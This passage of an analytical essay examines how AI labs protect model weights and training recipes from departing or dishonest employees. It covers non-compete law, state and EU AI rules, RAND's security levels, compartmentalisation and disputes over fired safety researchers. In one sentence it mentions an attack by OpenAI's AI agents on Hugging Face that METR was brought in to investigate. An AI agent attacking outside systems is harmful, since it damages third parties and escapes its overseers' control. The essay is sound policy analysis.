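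Some American courts outside California give employers another option, the inevitable disclosure doctrine. If a judge finds that a former employee's new job is so similar to her old one that she can't avoid using what she knows, the judge can temporarily bar her from taking it. In 1995, a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from starting a job at Quaker for several months, because he knew PepsiCo's plans for competing with Quaker's drinks. PepsiCo did not have to show that he had taken any documents.

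The inevitable disclosure doctrine would suit AI labs, since an engineer who knows a training recipe can hardly plan a training run without thinking about that recipe. But California rejects the doctrine. Tishler traces this to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which a state appeals court reasoned that the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete after the fact. Similarly, the DTSA lets a federal judge put conditions on a person's new job if there is evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, but not merely because of what the person knows.

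The policy lets engineers leave bad employers, lets new companies hire experienced people, and helps methods spread faster. But it also leaves a California lab with almost no legal way to delay the loss of know-how that an engineer carries in her head. The lab can sue over particular secrets after she has used them, if it finds out.

### Paying people to wait

Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, can use non-competes that a Californian lab couldn't enforce. English courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was using non-competes for some UK staff, who were paid while they waited. The wait was reportedly often six months for people working on models like Gemini, and a year for some senior researchers.

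A waiting period between jobs protects remembered methods by letting them go out of date. At the threefold yearly progress estimated earlier, a six-month wait would use up a six-month lead. A two-year lead, however, would still be worth a threefold gain in effective compute after a one-year wait. General judgement about how to run a training project goes out of date much more slowly, so the new employer still gets a good engineer.

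Paying departing researchers to stay out of the field for a time is a moderate expense for these companies. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people know a lab's important methods, 10% leave each year and each earns $1 million a year. Six months' pay for every leaver would total $50 million a year, less than the roughly $70 million that a six-month lead could be worth to a rival on one $100 million training run. The greater harm may be to the researchers, who spend up to a year out of a fast-moving field, and to the lab's recruiting if candidates object.

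A non-compete does little against an engineer who has already copied files for a foreign government or criminal group, because the recipient doesn't need her to change jobs. It is mainly useful against an engineer who leaves for an ordinary job change and takes only what she remembers, which is the case trade secret law handles worst.

### Laws that require labs to protect weights

Trade secret law lets a lab take legal action against a thief but doesn't require the lab to guard anything. Newer AI laws impose security duties, which focus on model weights.

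California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, including by people inside the company. This requirement doesn't mention training recipes or code, and it sets no minimum standard for security. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

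SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer took a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the lab could therefore keep quiet, which may be one reason no such theft is known.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 required protections against unauthorised access to frontier models, and its list of safety incidents included the theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments then brought the Act much closer to SB 53, so its security duty, like SB 53's, appears to cover weights but not training recipes.

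The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter is far more detailed than either American law. It calls for a register of every device and location that holds a model's unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and background checks on people who could get access to them. It also lists insiders among the threats companies must plan for.

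Signatories must also report a serious security breach, including the removal of weights, within five days of learning about it, whether or not anyone has been injured. The security commitment stops applying to a model once a more capable one is free to download, even if the older model is still better at one dangerous skill.

The code's detailed measures concern weights, not recipes. The AI Act comes slightly closer to covering both. One of its recitals, which are introductory passages that help courts interpret a law, suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets", but a recital doesn't create a duty on its own.

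Lawmakers had some reason to single out weights, because these laws are mostly about catastrophic misuse and a thief can misuse stolen weights without training anything. That reason is weakest when the thief is a state with large computing clusters, which could use stolen methods to build its own dangerous models. To protect recipes, a lab still depends mainly on trade secret claims, which it can lose if it hasn't taken reasonable measures to keep the recipe secret.

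## Which insider controls protect which asset

Since the law does little about a method that an engineer remembers, a lab depends mostly on limiting what she can access and copy. Controls that work well for weights do little for small files, and most of those that work for small files can't protect what she remembers. The main exception is compartmentalisation, which gives each engineer access only to the information her work needs, so she never learns the rest.

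### Seven controls

The table below matches seven common controls to the assets they protect best. The entries on how much research time each control takes up are judgements, because nobody seems to have measured it.

| Control | Protects best | What it stops | What it misses | Cost to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-only storage | Weights | Copies on laptops, where Levandowski, Zhang and Ding all had their files | Stray checkpoints, customers' copies, and documents that people need to read | Low for people who only query a model, high for people who study its inner workings |
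| Egress control | Weights | A terabyte leaving quickly | Photographs, memory and small files sent by permitted routes | Low for office work, delays for anyone who moves large datasets |
| Two-person approval | Weights and a few top secrets | One dishonest employee, or one stolen password | A friendly or hurried approver | A short wait per request, longer at night |
| Device and removable-media rules | Code and documents | Copies to personal laptops, phones and drives | Phone cameras, unless the lab also bans phones | A second phone or laptop, and awkward travel |
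| Monitoring of unusual access | Code and documents taken in bulk | Long delays before discovery, and perhaps some attempts | Slow copying, and files the engineer uses every day | Little time, but some privacy |
| Structured exit procedures | Code and documents | Access after the last day, and some last-minute copying | Anything taken months earlier, and memory | Almost none until she leaves |
| Compartmentalisation | Recipes, infrastructure designs and know-how | One person collecting several teams' secrets | The secrets of her own team | High, because answers from other teams come late or incomplete |

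Device rules would have obstructed most of the older thefts. To stop insiders, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that labs bar personal devices and removable drives from AI research, close unused ports, and restrict screenshots and copying between programs. Those rules would have made it hard for Levandowski to use his portable drive and for Zhang to use his wife's laptop. They might also have stopped Ding from pasting Google's documents into Apple Notes, if Google had treated it as an unapproved program. But Chen Li-ming photographed screens at TSMC with his phone, which a lab can prevent only by keeping phones out of the room.

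Monitoring software typically learns what is normal for each employee and flags deviations. It should flag someone like Zhang, whose database activity jumped just before he resigned. Ding is much harder to detect this way because he copied more than 1,000 files over 346 days, or about three a day, and opening three relevant documents a day is normal for an engineer.

The software also has to watch the right systems. In the case of the recorder behind OpenAI's television, the FBI alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan spent about a month asking an AI productivity agent about meeting-room calendars and capabilities, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*. The questions allegedly ended on 16 September, 12 days before he is said to have installed the device. OpenAI said its internal AI models later helped to identify him, but spotting the questions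 at the time would have been more useful.

An exit procedure takes little work. The lab promptly cuts off every account and door pass, recovers its devices, asks the engineer to confirm that she has returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds her of what she agreed to keep secret. Ding still had the earlier files when he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, so a signature is mainly useful as evidence later. The lab would learn more by searching the logs from her whole time at the company. If the logs already exist, searching three years of them shouldn't take much more work than searching 30 days, although somebody has to look into the false alarms.

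### RAND's two scales side by side

RAND rates how well a lab protects its weights on five weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and its algorithmic insights on five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Each number stands for the same class of attacker on both scales. The measures in this table are examples from much longer lists.

| Level | Attacker | Measures for weights (WSL) | Measures that the insight level (ISL) adds |
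|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited skills, a few days and $1,000 | Multi-factor login, password rules, encrypted disks | Software that looks for intruders on laptops and networks |
| 2 | One capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encrypted, with a log of every access | Need-to-know sharing, centrally managed phones and laptops, exit procedures |
| 3 | Ten experienced hackers with several months and $1 million, or an insider | No private copies, metered output, at most 20 people who can copy the file | Formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives, behavioural monitoring, screening of new staff |
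| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's resources | A cap on everything that leaves a protected site | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, no phones in secure areas, searches at the door, limits on foreign travel |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | A tamper-proof device that runs the model but can't release the weights | Security clearances, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

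The insight levels build on the weight levels. A lab that wants ISL3 protection for a recipe should have an appropriate weight level for the models behind it, then add the measures in the last column. One reason is that weights reveal some of the methods used to make them, so staff who can copy a model can take part of the recipe even if the design documents are locked away. Both scales also include many ordinary security measures, such as login rules and encryption, that a lab needs whichever asset it is protecting.

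RAND puts insiders at level 3 with criminal gangs because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment. But insiders start with access, and the measures against the two groups only partly overlap. A lab could spend its money on keeping hackers out, complete most of the level 3 measures, and still be weak against its own staff. An engineer who leaves for a competitor is a level 3 problem, while one who works for a foreign intelligence service is closer to level 4 or 5 because she has a state's help.

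Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a lab might reasonably hold its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Its weights would then be protected against most operations by leading state hackers, but its recipes would depend on managers sharing them sensibly, and neither ISL2 nor WSL2 is designed to stop insiders. That could be a sound choice for a lab with one dangerous model and methods that everybody else already knows, but a poor one for a lab worried about departing engineers, who have so far taken documents and code. Protecting insights strongly and weights weakly makes less sense on RAND's account because of what the weights reveal.

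### What compartments ask of a researcher

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical researcher on the data team who wants to know how a new recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. If her lab has no barriers between teams, she gets the whole recipe. They also describe what happens to her request at the higher levels.

- At ISL2 she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary without the recipe. No software enforces this.
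- At ISL3 each team's secrets have a codeword, and staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment. Someone cleared for the recipe writes her a sanitised summary. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert because these two teams have never exchanged anything before.
- At ISL4 two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark. Software tags any document she makes from it and limits where she can send it.
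- At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through staff who aren't cleared to see technical content, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and the lab moves it by hand on a storage device.

It seems optimistic to assume she gets a useful answer every time. In research, a good answer usually leads to another question, and whoever writes a sanitised summary has to guess which details matter to someone else's work. If each exchange at ISL5 took a week, a question that needed four rounds would take a month, a sizeable part of a six-month lead.

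Compartments reduce the number of people who can take a recipe with them when they leave. If 1,000 people know a recipe and 10% of staff leave each year, about 100 people a year leave knowing it. If only 50 people know it, about five do. Aschenbrenner claimed in Situational Awareness that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets in 2024. He guessed that only dozens at each lab need the key details. If so, a lab could keep a recipe from most of its staff without stopping the people who use it.

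But the remaining five leavers know the recipe best, and engineers tend to take what they worked on. Executives are another gap, because they hear about every project. A microphone in their meeting room can pick up secrets from several compartments. A lab can sweep its rooms for listening devices, as Anthropic said in 2024 it planned to do.

The canary trap, one of the ISL4 measures, can interfere with research. The lab gives different people slightly different versions of a recipe or its settings so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. A researcher who trains a model on an altered setting could waste an expensive experiment, so the lab would have to choose alterations that don't affect the results, and it can't always know which those are.

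### What developers say they will protect

The frontier labs' published safety frameworks concentrate on weights. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following unilaterally. Anthropic plans to keep its security at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections, but those protections don't cover the employees best placed to take the weights.

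That gap used to be narrower. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026), the policy before May 2025 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revision that month, shortly before Anthropic activated ASL-3, excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The policy therefore no longer claimed to protect against a skilled engineer acting purely for herself.

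The industry recommendations are much more demanding. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends protecting weights at roughly RAND's level 4. It also thinks a developer should be able to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could get significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe. This recommendation concerns misuse inside the company more than theft. Developers would not have to treat rivals who follow the same safety rules as threats to their weights, although a departing engineer is likely to join a rival.

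Anthropic's policy barely covers training recipes. It lets the company redact training methods from its public risk reports, but it doesn't promise any particular level of protection for recipes. Anthropic does plan to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, which could well catch someone copying a recipe.

An older Anthropic plan, from October 2024, went further on recipes. It described clearance levels and permissions for each role, governing access to assets "including training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings for a run). It also included monitoring access to the company's most valuable intellectual property and planting fake model weights as bait for intruders. The plan was non-binding, though Anthropic may have carried out all of it. A company has a commercial reason to guard its recipes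 anyway, so their absence from a policy on catastrophic risk is weak evidence that it neglects them.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that can automate it. RAND's level 2 isn't designed to stop insiders, so the recommended security is meant to stop a dishonest engineer only for models that reach the AI research thresholds.

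OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, ties security requirements to how dangerous a model's abilities are. A training recipe has no danger rating until someone trains a model with it. xAI's 2025 framework is worded more broadly and aims to stop motivated non-state thieves from taking critical information about its models. That could cover an employee taking a recipe, but the wording is too vague for an outsider to check compliance.

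Labs may do more to protect their assets than they promise in public. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened internal security after DeepSeek released its models early that year. Under a practice called tenting, which OpenAI had applied to o1, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to a project before discussing it in shared office space. OpenAI also kept some technology on isolated computers, used fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and blocked internet connections unless somebody had approved them. The account came from people close to the company and not from a published policy, so OpenAI could relax these measures without telling anyone. Tenting protects ideas and recipes, while blocking unapproved connections mainly protects weights, so OpenAI was apparently trying to protect both.

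### Three orders of priority

A lab with limited money and patience has to decide what to secure first.

The case for protecting weights first is that controls on them disrupt little work and their theft causes an immediate loss. RAND chose to study weights partly because a thief who has them needs only chips and knowledge of the architecture to use the model. RAND thought the architecture was harder to protect than the weights, since many researchers and engineers have to know it and one person can remember it. Few people need to read the weight file, so restricting access to it affects few people. If controls took 5% of each affected person's time, a lab would lose the equivalent of five researchers if controls on weights affected 100 people, and 50 if controls on recipes affected 1,000.

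This argument is strongest for an unreleased model, or for one with dangerous abilities that no public model has. It is weaker for an ordinary commercial model, since an open model of similar quality usually appears within months. It also has little to do with what departing engineers are known to take.

People who would protect recipes first can cite that record, which includes no weights. Aschenbrenner argues in Situational Awareness that methods need protection years before weights do. This makes protecting recipes more urgent, since a lab can't take back a method once it has left.

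But recipes make an awkward first priority because a lab can never finish securing them. Once it has dealt with personal devices, bulk downloads and careless sharing, the remaining risk is mostly what engineers remember, and each further measure costs more and achieves less. Aschenbrenner himself thought that protecting weights against states would take years of preparation, including changes to hardware and data centres. A lab that waited until its recipes were safe would start protecting its weights far too late.

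A lab could instead bring all its assets up to a common baseline and then add protection according to value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend an order, but their findings fit this one fairly well. They say that levels 1 and 2 follow ordinary good practice and cost little, and that many labs may already meet them. A managed laptop or a prompt exit procedure protects several assets at once, so the lab doesn't have to decide which matters most.

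For departing engineers, though, a baseline at level 2 is too low. It would need some level 3 measures, such as the ban on removable drives, behavioural monitoring and a list of who has access to each sensitive project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that all of level 3 is within reach of a normal company and point out that defence contractors already work in much the same way. The lab could then focus the rest of its effort on a few items, perhaps the weights of its next model and one recipe that 30 people know and no rival seems close to finding. It could leave most old checkpoints at the baseline.

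The value of an asset is hard to judge. A lab may not know that a dull data-filtering rule is worth more than a celebrated new architecture until a rival copies one of them, and teams have an incentive to label their own work as vital. Even so, ordering assets by value suits the problem of departing engineers best, because it doesn't depend on guessing what the next one to leave will want.

Secure buildings, staff screening and supplier checks take more than a few weeks to put in place, so they need an early start whichever order a lab chooses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any lab that might need level 3 or higher within several years to begin preparing them now.

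### Slower research

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disagreed sharply about security measures that would damage productivity, collaboration or company culture. Both sides generally accepted the need for security and the drawbacks of strong measures, but they differed over whether protecting particular secrets justified those drawbacks. Since the panel was mostly security specialists, it probably estimated the benefits better than the drawbacks.

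A lab's record of failed experiments is valuable partly because it stops people from repeating them. If the lab restricts the record to one team, researchers on other teams will repeat some of those failures, and nobody may notice because the teams can't see each other's work.

Aschenbrenner answered the objection that security slows research by arguing that every lab should accept the same slowdown, and that the slowdown will be smaller if labs tighten security gradually. He expected the US government to demand a crackdown eventually, and thought that suddenly imposing strict rules on unprepared labs would do far more damage. People probably adapt better to gradual changes, but a lab that doubts the crackdown is coming would be slowing its research early for rules it might never need.

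### Staff who raise concerns

The more serious objection is that secrecy rules can silence employees who think their company is being reckless. In early October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for handling sensitive information outside its procedures, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were safety researchers who had recently posted publicly about the dangers of AI.

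In an open letter, the three fired researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details before sharing material.

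OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that the firings had nothing to do with safety debates. It gave no details of the information or the breach.

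An outsider can't tell from this who is right. The researchers had criticised the AI industry openly for weeks and kept their jobs, which supports OpenAI's side a little. Korbak had written in September that he was glad to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with the company. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on what the investigation found, because they know that three critics lost their jobs over information rules and that at least one says he was doing his work.

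In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it wasn't clear what information they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of tighter secrecy at AI labs, had been on OpenAI's team for controlling future superintelligent systems. He later said in a podcast interview that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with outside researchers to get their comments. By his own account, he was dismissed for something researchers do routinely.

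Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards, so that staff can report security concerns, including abuses by insiders, without fear of reprisal. This is useful against theft. At Apple, for example, a colleague noticed Jizhong Chen taking photographs before any software did. But a worry that a model is dangerous, or that the company is hiding test results, isn't obviously a security concern.

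The measures at ISL4 could make such worries harder to voice. A lab at that level reviews papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work, and monitors staff for unusual meetings and communications. Monitoring that detects an engineer talking to a foreign buyer would also detect one talking to a journalist or a regulator.

Anthropic has a separate policy that prohibits retaliation against employees who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A version it published in March 2026 added more ways to report and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. The policy covers safety promises as well as security, but only those in the Responsible Scaling Policy, and reports go to the company itself.

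American law gives some protection to employees who take concerns outside the company. The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report a suspected violation of the law. California's SB 53 also protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. Neither law clearly covers disclosures to an independent evaluator such as METR.

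This gap will matter more if labs let evaluators work inside their offices, as OpenAI says it will. The evaluators will need to see information the company otherwise keeps secret, and safety staff will have to decide quickly what they may share. A lab could write down in advance what staff may share and name someone who can approve other disclosures. This would take little effort and make a real breach easier to prove.
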